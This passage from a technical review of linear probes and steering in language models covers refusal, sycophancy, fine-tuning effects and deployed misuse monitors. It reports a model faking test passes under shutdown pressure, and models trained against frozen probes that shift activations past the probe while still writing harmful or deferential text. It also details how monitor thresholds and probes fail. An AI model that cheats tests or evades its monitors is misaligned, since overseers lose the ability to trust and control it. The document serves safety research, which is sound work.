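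Steering along the response direction lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7 out of 100, and steering through the transmission circuit lowered it to 39.4. This circuit contained 2,998 edges, about 4% of the candidate edges, which was about the same share as for refusal.

Reconstructing the sycophancy component along the prompt direction to the 85% standard took 16,451 edges, compared with 699 for refusal. For the response direction, the largest circuit tested had 14,656 edges and reached only 77%. The sycophancy and refusal counts are not strictly comparable, because the refusal search set the component to zero, while the sycophancy search replaced it with its value under the opposite instruction.

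The most informative test examined how the model's activations naturally differed between the two instructions. The researchers stored a sycophantic and a normal answer to each question and measured how strongly the model preferred the sycophantic one. They then ran the model under the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its layer 20 activations with their values under the opposite instruction.

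| Part replaced | Share of the preference shift removed |
|---|---|
| Component along the response direction | 29.73% |
| Everything perpendicular to it | 48.51% |
| The complete activation | 80.80% |

The response direction therefore carries less than a third of the instruction's effect, and the rest of the activation carries more. Still, 29.73% is a lot for one number out of thousands, and it is over a third of the effect of replacing the complete activation. That replacement probably fell short of 100% because it covered only the response, so later layers could still use the original instruction in the prompt.

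Sycophancy can also fall without much change in the component along the response direction. Removing 50 edges, chosen for their part in the natural difference between the instructions, lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while removing random edges lowered it only to 72.0. The same edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference along that direction.

The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.7% for sycophancy measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that refusal depends on one direction and sycophancy on many. The refusal test measures how much of the damage from an intervention one component can repair, when the intervention was designed to remove that component. The sycophancy test measures how much of a natural difference one component explains. A matching test for refusal would replace the component on a harmful prompt with its value on a similar harmless one. Reblitz-Richardson's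 swaps in OLMo came close to that, and a single harmfulness direction reproduced only 33% of the effect on the refusal reading.

The sycophancy test also used the response direction, although the prompt direction had steered more than twice as well. A model that follows an instruction to flatter may use different mechanisms from one that gives in to an objection. The study is good evidence that a direction can steer sycophancy through a compact circuit without explaining how the model normally produces it, but it is weaker evidence that refusal is simpler.

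### Changing one behaviour and measuring the other

If refusal and sycophancy shared a direction, intervening on one should affect the other. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) looked for such a link in three Qwen3.5 models. It identified a sycophancy feature from pairs of responses, added it to the activations during fine-tuning, then removed it before testing the models. In the 35-billion-parameter model, sycophancy fell by 62.0% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while refusal of harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, refusal fell. Random directions sometimes increased refusal at least as much as the sycophancy feature did.

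A link between refusal and sycophancy did appear when the user applied pressure. Ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy made the models less likely to keep refusing when a harmful request ended with an appeal to comply. This drop was smaller in some of the models trained with the feature. The two behaviours may therefore overlap most when refusing requires the model to resist the user.

Buchan raises the possibility that steering a model away from agreement also activates its refusal mechanism. Work that Buchan cites found that steering vectors for seemingly harmless traits, including sycophancy, can change how often jailbreaks succeed, and that the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction predicts the change. Buchan's steering direction contrasts disagreement with agreement, so it could overlap with refusal too. An experimenter who ablates a sycophancy direction should measure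 refusal before and after, even if the study isn't about refusal.

### An experiment on cheating

A 2026 forum experiment tested a third behaviour and found a similar gap between steering and ablation. Its author told Gemma-2-2B that it had failed a coding task seven times and would be shut down after one more failure, and gave it the chance to fake a pass. The model cheated in 26% of unsteered runs. Steering along emotion directions for calm and confidence moved the rate between 4% and 44%, depending on the sign. The author also trained a probe to detect cheating in the responses. Removing the probe's direction from every token changed the cheating rate by an average of 0 points over three conditions according to one judge model, and −9 points according to another.

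The author concludes that adding directions works and suppressing them does not. But the added emotion directions came from contrasting stories and acted at one layer, while the suppressed direction came from a classifier and acted at a later layer. The author never ablated the emotion directions, so the source of the direction or the layer could explain the difference just as well as the choice between adding and suppressing. The scoring was also unreliable. For one set of responses generated without either intervention, one judge counted 80% as cheating and the other 33%. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment could have missed a 20-point effect in any single condition.

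## Before-and-after studies: probe readings when training changes the behaviour

Ablation changes a model's activations but not its weights, while further training changes the weights and often the behaviour. To test whether a probe's reading changes with the behaviour, researchers train a probe on the original model, freeze it, and apply it to the same model after more training.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

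Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can make a chat model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the data are harmless. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines to explain how to rob a bank. It starts writing a plan after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, but still declines after the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The refusal rate alone is not enough to tell whether the Alpaca model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or still distinguishes them but refuses less often.

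Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model three times on each of five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions, GSM8K contains maths questions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. These 120 runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Another 18 runs changed all the weights of two models.

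A language model judged the answers to 288 harmful requests. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models by the paper's definition, a rise in compliance of at least 10 percentage points. In the most compliant model, a version of Ministral-8B, compliance rose from 24.3% to 91.7%. Of the 84 models, 81 were trained on general instructions and three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K.

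The probes were logistic regressions trained on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. Cao and colleagues applied them at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, where the model starts its answer. These are roughly the positions where earlier work found harmfulness and refusal, respectively. AUROC was close to 1 at both, so they used a measure that can still register a change:

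d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before. The table gives median retention first for models whose refusal weakened, then for models that kept refusing.

| Probe and test prompts | End of request: weakened / kept | End of template: weakened / kept |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, main test set | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
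| Refitted probe, main test set | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, XSTest | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.96 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the original probe worked as well as before in every model on the main test set, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. In models where refusal weakened, the activations had typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless means, but the two groups were still separated along the probe's direction.

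At the end of the template, the scores of harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests did not change. The original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The probe still generally ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Refitting the linear probe recovered only about half of the loss, raising retention from 0.38 to 0.67. That half came from a change in how the model encodes the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

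Some of the change at this token is unrelated to harm. Fine-tuning trains the model on answers, and the model computes the first word of each answer at this token. A probe for the length of the request also lost separation there. But the harmfulness reading followed refusal more closely. For each of the eight original models, every fine-tuned version that refused less retained less separation than every version that kept refusing. Across all 138 fine-tuned versions, the rank correlation between retained separation and the rise in compliance was −0.87.

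The reading also differed between the requests that a fine-tuned model answered and those it refused. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the median reading at the end of the template was 0.39 for answered requests and 0.62 for refused ones. The original model's readings were much worse at predicting which requests the fine-tuned model would answer. However, one request's reading fell from 0.97 to 0.30 and the fine-tuned model still refused it.

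The reading changed early in training. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, retention had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This doesn't prove that the change in the reading caused the change in behaviour, because a compliance rate counts only the requests that the model has switched from refusing to answering. It can therefore lag behind an average score even if both reflect the same gradual shift.

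### Results on unfamiliar requests

The near-perfect separation at the end of the request depends partly on the test set, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. Before fine-tuning, the probes separated harmful from ordinary requests from new sources with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set written to look harmful. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at most 0.07, but retention at the end of the request was 0.84 where refusal had weakened, so the reading was not fully intact on these prompts.

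The two probe positions also produced different errors. At the original threshold, the probe at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. The probe at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and 1% to 6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Chat models tend to refuse OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so the end-of-template probe seems to track the model's inclination to refuse, while the end-of-request probe seems to track the content of the request more closely.

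### Why an unchanged reading does not identify a cause

Refusals fell after training while the probe's reading at the end of the request stayed the same, so the behaviour can change without a change in the reading. This does not show whether the original model's refusals depended on that reading.

If a probe's score stays the same when fine-tuning stops a model's refusals, the refusals may or may not have depended on that score. Suppose the score is 1 for harmful requests both before and after fine-tuning. One model refuses when the score exceeds 0.5, and fine-tuning raises this threshold to 1.5. In another model, refusal depends on a different signal, which fine-tuning lowers from 1 to 0 for harmful requests. Both models stop refusing, but only the first model's refusals depended on the score. Ablating the probe's direction in the original models would distinguish them, because only the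 first would stop refusing.

A reading that changes with the behaviour is also ambiguous. The component the probe reads at the end of the template may drive refusal, or training may have changed both through something else at the same token. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Some outside evidence supports the first explanation, because the difference in means at this token is close to the direction that Arditi and colleagues ablated to silence refusal in ordinary chat models. Retention of this difference was 0.43 where refusal had weakened and 0.88 elsewhere. A direct test would be to restore the component to its original value in a fine-tuned model and count how many refusals return.

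### Whether safety occupies separate directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate set of directions underlying refusal in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. With such a set, developers might have been able to protect refusal by keeping fine-tuning away from those directions. The researchers extracted the main directions of the change in weights between a base model and its safety-trained version. Both useful and harmful training were more effective when restricted to these directions than when restricted to random ones. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing the directions from the update reduced the model's mathematical ability as well as its harmfulness.

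They also report that harmful and helpful prompts produce activations in overlapping regions. This is compatible with the accurate probes in the benign fine-tuning study, because the overlap measure compares the main directions in which two sets of vectors extend. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (±10, 1) and helpful prompts have activations (±10, −1). Both sets extend mainly along coordinate 1, but a probe on coordinate 2 separates them perfectly. A probe can therefore be accurate even if the model has no region reserved for harmful content.

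### Scores that shift while the ranking survives

A monitor can fail after a model update even if its AUROC hardly changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harmful-prompt probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then reused both probes and thresholds unchanged after 16 public model updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058.

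If benign scores follow a bell curve and keep the same spread, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. If harmful scores rise by the same amount, every pair of prompts stays in the same order, so the AUROC is unchanged. Shire and Kim found that real updates also changed the spread. Resetting the threshold using stored benign prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the first phase, without any new labels.

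In the benign fine-tuning study, the threshold at the end of the template failed in the opposite way. Scores on harmful prompts fell, so the probe missed more of those prompts. Scores on benign prompts did not change, so recalculating the false-alarm rate on them would not have revealed the failure.

Training on harmful examples can degrade a probe's performance more. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on a few such examples, a frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942, depending on the layer and the training run. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.813, so the probe's lowest scores were barely better. The probe's accuracy at the original threshold ranged from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.85. Moving the threshold improved accuracy in many cases but reduced it in some.

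### Training a model against a harmfulness probe

The training in those studies did not target the probe, but a developer can also train a model to lower a probe's score, in the hope that the behaviour will change too. The workshop paper *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) tests this on models that answer harmful requests, as does *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a longer paper with a similar design.

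The longer paper starts from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in safeguards, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had lost its refusals through directional ablation. The researchers trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign responses. At each step the model wrote new responses, a probe scored every token in them, and the researchers adjusted the model to reduce

loss = average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

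A positive probe score z indicates harmful content. The first term reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The second term penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary instructions, to keep the model useful.

With a frozen probe, the scores improved but the responses stayed largely harmful. The workshop paper's explanation is that the model shifted its activations across the probe's fixed boundary while still encoding harmfulness. For example, suppose harmful tokens score 3 and benign ones −2, with the boundary at 0. A shift that lowers every score by 4 gives −1 and −6, so the probe classifies both groups as benign. The gap is still 5, so a new probe can separate the groups, and later layers can adjust to the shift and produce the same text. A monitor that relied on the frozen probe would have passed harmful responses as safe.

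Retraining the probe removes this escape. In the example, a new probe would place its boundary near −3.5 and flag the harmful tokens again. Updating the probe after every change to the model substantially reduced harmful compliance, with a modest loss of usefulness. Training a new probe from scratch at every step also worked in the workshop study. The improvement held up against attacks that add optimised text to the prompt.

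Retraining made the models' responses safer, but it rarely restored outright refusals. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses switched to unrelated harmless content. A phrase-based refusal score would miss this improvement, and a harmfulness score would not show that the model had stopped answering the question.

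The longer paper reports a similar gain in honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested whether its answers under pressure contradicted its stated beliefs. In one example, a user insists that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed and asks for an article proving it. The original model writes the article, while the trained one says the claim is false. The original model's response resembles sycophancy, but the paper does not test capitulation.

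After training with updated probes, a freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as in the original model, although the behaviour had become rarer. This result doesn't show which direction the behaviour depended on, because the probe's direction moved during training and the updates could also have changed any later computation that used it.

### Reinforcement learning against a sycophancy reading

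A small experiment at Stanford found the same kind of gap for sycophancy. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered two-choice science questions after a user said they believed the wrong answer. A judge model rated how much each response deferred to the user on a scale from 0 to 100.

The sycophancy direction was the difference in mean activation between responses written under instructions to please the user and those written under instructions to be honest. Steering the original model along this direction was enough to make it sycophantic, raising its judged sycophancy from 4 to 90. The experiment then compared three rewards on 200 held-out questions.

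| Reward | Change in judged deference | Change in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correct answers, minus judged deference (two runs) | −4.43 and −7.48 | +0.29 and +0.22 |
| Correct answers, minus judged deference and the reading | −1.69 | −2.76 |

When the reward penalised only judged deference, judged deference fell slightly, while the probe reading rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation (SD = 2.22). When the reward also penalised the probe reading, the reading fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but the fall in judged deference was not statistically significant.

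The weighting of the penalties explains much of this. Lowering the reading by one standard deviation raised the reward as much as lowering the judge's score by 100 points. The reading used in the reward, which came from the original weights, fell by 2.01 on the held-out questions. That fall adds about 0.91 units of reward, compared with 0.017 for the fall in judged deference. A smaller weight on the reading might have given a different result, but the experiment used only one weight.

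The model evaded the direction mostly by learning to write text that scored low on it but that the judge found about as deferential as before. This differs from how the models trained against a frozen harmfulness probe evaded theirs. During training, the reading came from the original weights applied to the new responses, so the model could earn this part of the reward only by changing what it wrote. Running the final responses through the original model reproduced 73% of the fall in the reading, and the changed weights accounted for the other 27%.

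The word "collapse" overstates the result. The 95% interval for the change in judged deference, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about −5.5 to +2.1 points. This includes the 4.43-point fall in one of the other runs, so the model may have become somewhat less deferential. The experiment used one model, one task and one layer, and included only one run with the combined reward. It also never ablated the direction, so it does not show whether the original model's deference depended on that direction.

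### Causal effects that change during training

Training can change a direction's effect on behaviour even if a probe can still read the feature. Anthropic reports a similar result in its 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers took transcripts of the model misbehaving during coding tasks, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions became more common over post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

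The researchers tried to explain these changes with sparse autoencoder features, but the "causal effects of individual features often changed" during post-training, so an increase in a feature's activation could not by itself explain an increase in the behaviour. They also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect under steering and the change in its activation over post-training.

Another experiment in the system card shows that one feature's effect can vary within a single model. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Steering against a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Steering strongly towards the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model described the task as unsafe and refused. So a higher reading on such a feature could precede either the bad action or a refusal.

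The forum post *A Necessity Check for Linear Safety Probes* quotes Anthropic's remark as a concern about deployed safety probes. The remark is about features linked to misbehaviour in coding tasks, and Anthropic did not test refusal or sycophancy probes in that work. The post also names a companion experiment, "Fine-Tuning Silently Breaks Linear Safety Monitors", and says in one sentence that the gap between detection and silencing appeared under fine-tuning too. It links to code but gives no results for the experiment, which appears to have no separate write-up.

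To test whether fine-tuning changes the direction that causes a behaviour, an experiment would need to ablate the probe's direction before fine-tuning, then ablate both that direction and a refitted one afterwards. If ablating the old direction no longer suppressed the behaviour but ablating the refitted one did, the causal direction would have changed.

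## Probes in service as monitors, and whether a detector must be a cause

Several AI laboratories have published accounts of probes that monitor their models, mostly for requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. The laboratories focus on how well a probe detects misuse and how much computation it needs, and pay little attention to whether its direction drives any behaviour. Their results are relevant to whether a monitor needs a causal direction.

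### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests resemble ordinary security work, such as checking code for vulnerabilities, so a detector can easily raise false alarms. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

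A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of code, because averaging diluted the signal. For example, if 50 harmful tokens score 10 and 9,950 other tokens score −1, the average is −0.945, and the probe classifies the prompt as benign. Using the highest running average instead reduced the misses to 1.7%, but it flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts, because a long prompt has many chances to produce one high score.

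The team selected a nonlinear probe for further tests. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks rewritten as narratives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
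| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| Linear probe, average score | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the language-model classifiers. According to one figure caption, it outperforms language models, but in the main results it performs slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The error bars are wide, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

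A cascade combines the two kinds of classifier by using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system uses the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the prompt to a language model when the score is in between. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, again with wide error bars.

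Kramár and colleagues report that these findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They give less detail about what happens after an alarm, and say only that the system can run a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing.

### Monitors at other laboratories

Anthropic's system does use a linear probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe scores each exchange while the model is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

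z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

A linear probe requires very little computation, even if it reads every layer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, it takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic tested the system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, running it on real traffic without acting on its output. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalations ended without a flag. A first-stage probe can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, as long as it rarely misses a harmful exchange.

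The probe also made different mistakes from classifiers that read the text. On attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with those of a text classifier than the scores of two text classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam with language models that read the text. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that keeps a running memory of the conversation. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of benign transcripts in a calibration set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long transcripts of AI agents at work. Kimi K3, a language model from Moonshot, caught 72.7%. On short, isolated requests, which differ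 from the probe's training data, the language models were better at ranking harmful prompts above benign ones at low false-alarm rates.

Serving the probe slows output because the system holds back each token until the score arrives, even though calculating the score takes little compute. With 64 simultaneous users, Beam's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own.

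OpenAI uses similar monitors on its own research systems. According to SecurityWeek, activation classifiers inspect every token a model samples and escalate anomalies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI pairs the classifiers with automated investigators, which track the model's reasoning and tool use.

None of these accounts describes a probe for sycophancy, though such probes do appear in research. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) used one as a penalty during training, not as a monitor. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to detect the sentences in a model's written reasoning that commit it to agreeing with a mistaken user. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two classes) was 74% to 85%.

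A probe that is 80% accurate on both classes would produce many false alarms in service if one sentence in 20 were sycophantic. Out of 1,000 sentences, it would correctly flag 40 of the 50 sycophantic ones and wrongly flag 190 of the other 950, so only 17% of its alarms would be correct. It might still work as the first stage of a cascade, but the second stage would need a reliable way to recognise sycophancy.

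### What happens after an alarm

A monitor can log an alarm, pass the case to a stronger classifier or a person, or stop the response. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that connects probes to the software that serves language models. Each probe returns a signal to continue, flag or abort. It can run inline, where generation waits for its result, or in the background, where it can record a problem but not stop the response.

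An inline probe may take too long, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the system then continues without a result or ends the response. A background probe may fall behind. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, the library kept generation at full speed by discarding about half of the activations the probe should have read.

Khatri also trained a linear probe on GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 depending on the layer. When used inline, it scored a friendly remark at 0.025 and let the model continue. It scored an insult at 0.991 and ended the response after one token. On vLLM, a widely used serving engine, at least one more token usually appears after the probe flags the text, because the engine has already scheduled the next step.

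The library's first version can intervene only by ending the response, although its developers plan to add steering. Alfano and colleagues propose a gentler intervention, in which the system reacts to an alarm by redirecting the model towards a safe answer. If the model then refuses or gives harmless help, the probe's score should fall and the answer can continue.

This requires a probe that can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply to it, so Alfano and colleagues labelled short passages instead of whole transcripts. They compared the two kinds of label using a version of AUROC that counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%, with guessing again at 0.5. At one training setting, passage labels gave a score of 0.86 for finding harmful passages in the model's own output, compared with 0.61 for transcript labels. But transcript labels were slightly better for identifying which transcripts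 contained harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. Even the final probe flagged 21% of the benign passages in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign ones, although some of these passages seem to have been harmful but mislabelled.

None of these published systems removes the probe's direction from the model, although *A necessity check for linear safety probes* lists projection among the ways developers use probes. In a misuse monitor, ablating a direction that tracks harmful requests may weaken the model's own refusals, so a developer who wants to block such requests has no reason to do it. Ablation makes more sense for sycophancy, where the aim is to remove the behaviour that the probe detects.

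### Good rankings and bad alarms

A probe can rank examples well and still be useless at the false-alarm rate its operator can tolerate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested this on an AI agent that reads documents containing planted instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a probe predicted which attempts would carry out the planted instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold meant to raise false alarms on 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once.

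A few high-scoring safe cases are enough to produce such a result. Suppose that 6% of safe cases score above every unsafe case and the other 94% score below every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags only 5% of safe cases must fall within that top 6%. Every unsafe case scores below the threshold, so the probe catches none of them.

The unit of counting matters too. If a task gives a probe ten independent chances to raise a false alarm, and each has a probability of 5%, the probability of at least one is

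1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Setting a strict threshold also often takes more data than researchers have. In Gao's analysis, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases, because 0.95ⁿ first falls below 0.05 at n = 59.

Results for refusal were better. A monitor that combined activations with the visible text predicted refusals before the model responded, with an AUROC of 0.935. At the 5% setting, it caught 71.9% of them. That may be enough for research or a first-stage filter, but the monitor would miss more than a quarter of refusals if used alone.

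### What the detectors read

Many probes are accurate partly because they pick up on wording. In the tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias described earlier, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing the tokens that give a behaviour away lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. This supports the concern that sycophancy probes use textual cues. The study's results for models that never put the behaviour into words cover sandbagging and bias, so they do not show how well a probe would detect sycophancy without such cues.

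A probe can use information in the text and still be a good monitor. Gao points out that a fixed model's activations are a function of its input, so any information they contain about a behaviour could also be worked out from the complete input with unlimited computing power. A probe's advantage is that the model has already done much of that computation. The probe becomes unreliable when it depends on a cue that accompanies the behaviour in the training data but not elsewhere.

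Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, identified some of these cues in probes for harmful prompts. They trained the probes on last-token activations, taking harmful prompts from one collection and benign prompts from another. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well in most cases, which suggests that the collections were easy to separate by vocabulary alone.

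The probes often failed on harmful prompts from other collections. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% accuracy to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench. These two benchmarks contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy here is the share that the probe catches at its original threshold. Some of the loss may come from scores that shifted together, which a new threshold could correct. Similarly, in the study of benign fine-tuning, a probe with a fairly high AUROC on unfamiliar requests missed many harmful prompts at its original threshold.

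Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, for example turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The Llama probe still flagged 79% of the harmless versions of the AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after the team paraphrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which share alarming words with its unsafe ones. Training on XSTest, as Tsatsos did, reduces this problem.

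*The Illusion of Intent* reports that a probe's AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after words that strongly predicted malicious intent were removed. A score that far below chance means the probe ranked most malicious prompts below benign ones, so reversing its sign would raise the score above 0.90. The two kinds of prompt were still easy to tell apart after the edit, possibly because the edit itself made the malicious ones unusual.

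Prompt format can also confound a probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and found that they mainly responded to the structured format of standard benchmarks and did not transfer to free-form prompts.

### The case for requiring a cause

If ablating a probe's direction leaves the behaviour unchanged, the probe may be detecting a confound. The forum author behind the four-family necessity check explains such failures this way. The suspicion is reasonable, because the probes in the wording and format results all looked accurate until the data changed.

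A direction that the behaviour depends on is also preferable on logical grounds. If a model cannot refuse without a certain signal, a probe that reads that signal correctly will not miss any refusals. This holds even for prompts with an unfamiliar topic or style, as long as the model still produces refusals in the same way. There is no comparable reason to expect a cue such as sentence length to stay correlated with refusal.

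The argument covers misses but not false alarms. If refusal requires two signals together, either may appear alone in prompts that the model answers. An ablation experiment also establishes the dependence only for the prompts and model tested. Llama-2 7B, for example, depended on its refusal direction much more without its default system prompt than with it.

### The case for a stable correlation

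Someone defending a non-causal probe can argue that a monitor only has to indicate what the model is doing or about to do, not control it. A thermometer likewise shows that a patient has a fever, even though cooling the thermometer does not cure the patient. Gao makes a similar distinction between whether an intervention helps and whether an alarm is valid.

A thermometer works on the next patient because its reading is an effect of the patient's temperature, not a coincidental match. Likewise, a probe can be reliable without reading a cause of the behaviour if it reads something reliably produced by the same condition that produces the behaviour. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal that later layers use to produce a refusal, and a copy of that signal that they do not use. Suppose too that the harmful prompts in the training data happen to share a writing style.

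| What the probe reads | Ablation stops refusals | Accurate when style varies separately from harm |
|---|---|---|
| The signal that later layers use | Yes | Yes |
| The unused copy | No | Yes |
| Writing style | No | No |

Ablation cannot distinguish the unused copy from writing style, although only the copy makes a good monitor. A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence of a confound. Suppose the three possibilities are equally likely at first, and that ablation fails 30% of the time even when the probe reads the signal in use, because of incomplete erasure or self-repair. It always fails in the other two cases. After a failed ablation, the probability that the probe reads writing style is

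1 / (0.3 + 1 + 1) = 43%

It has risen only from 33%, and the unused copy is just as likely. Testing the probe on prompts in which style and harm vary separately is much more informative. Suppose accuracy collapses on such prompts 90% of the time if the probe reads style, and 10% of the time otherwise. After a collapse, the probability that it reads style is

0.9 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) = 82%

### Causal directions that detect badly

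A direction can also pass the ablation test and make a poor monitor. In the earlier example, harm is on coordinate 1, formality is on coordinate 2, and the difference in means is (1, 3). Projecting out that direction can silence refusal on prompts like those in the calibration set because it includes the causal part. But as a detector, it scores a harmful but informal prompt at (1, 0) as 0.32 and a harmless but formal one at (0, 3) as 2.85, because its readings mostly reflect formality.

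Some jailbreak prompts lower the refusal reading but not the harmfulness reading. A misuse monitor that reads the refusal direction would tend to miss these prompts, which are among the most important to catch. The harmfulness direction would therefore be the better choice for this monitor, even if ablating it had less effect on refusals.

The right test therefore depends on the monitor's purpose. The Gemini and Anthropic systems look for harmful requests or exchanges, whether or not the model would refuse, so silencing one of the model's behaviours is not a natural test of their accuracy. A causal test is more relevant for a probe that predicts capitulation, because the probe has to track something in the model that leads to capitulation. That test becomes essential if the developer also plans to steer or ablate along the probe's direction.

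### Probes without a single direction

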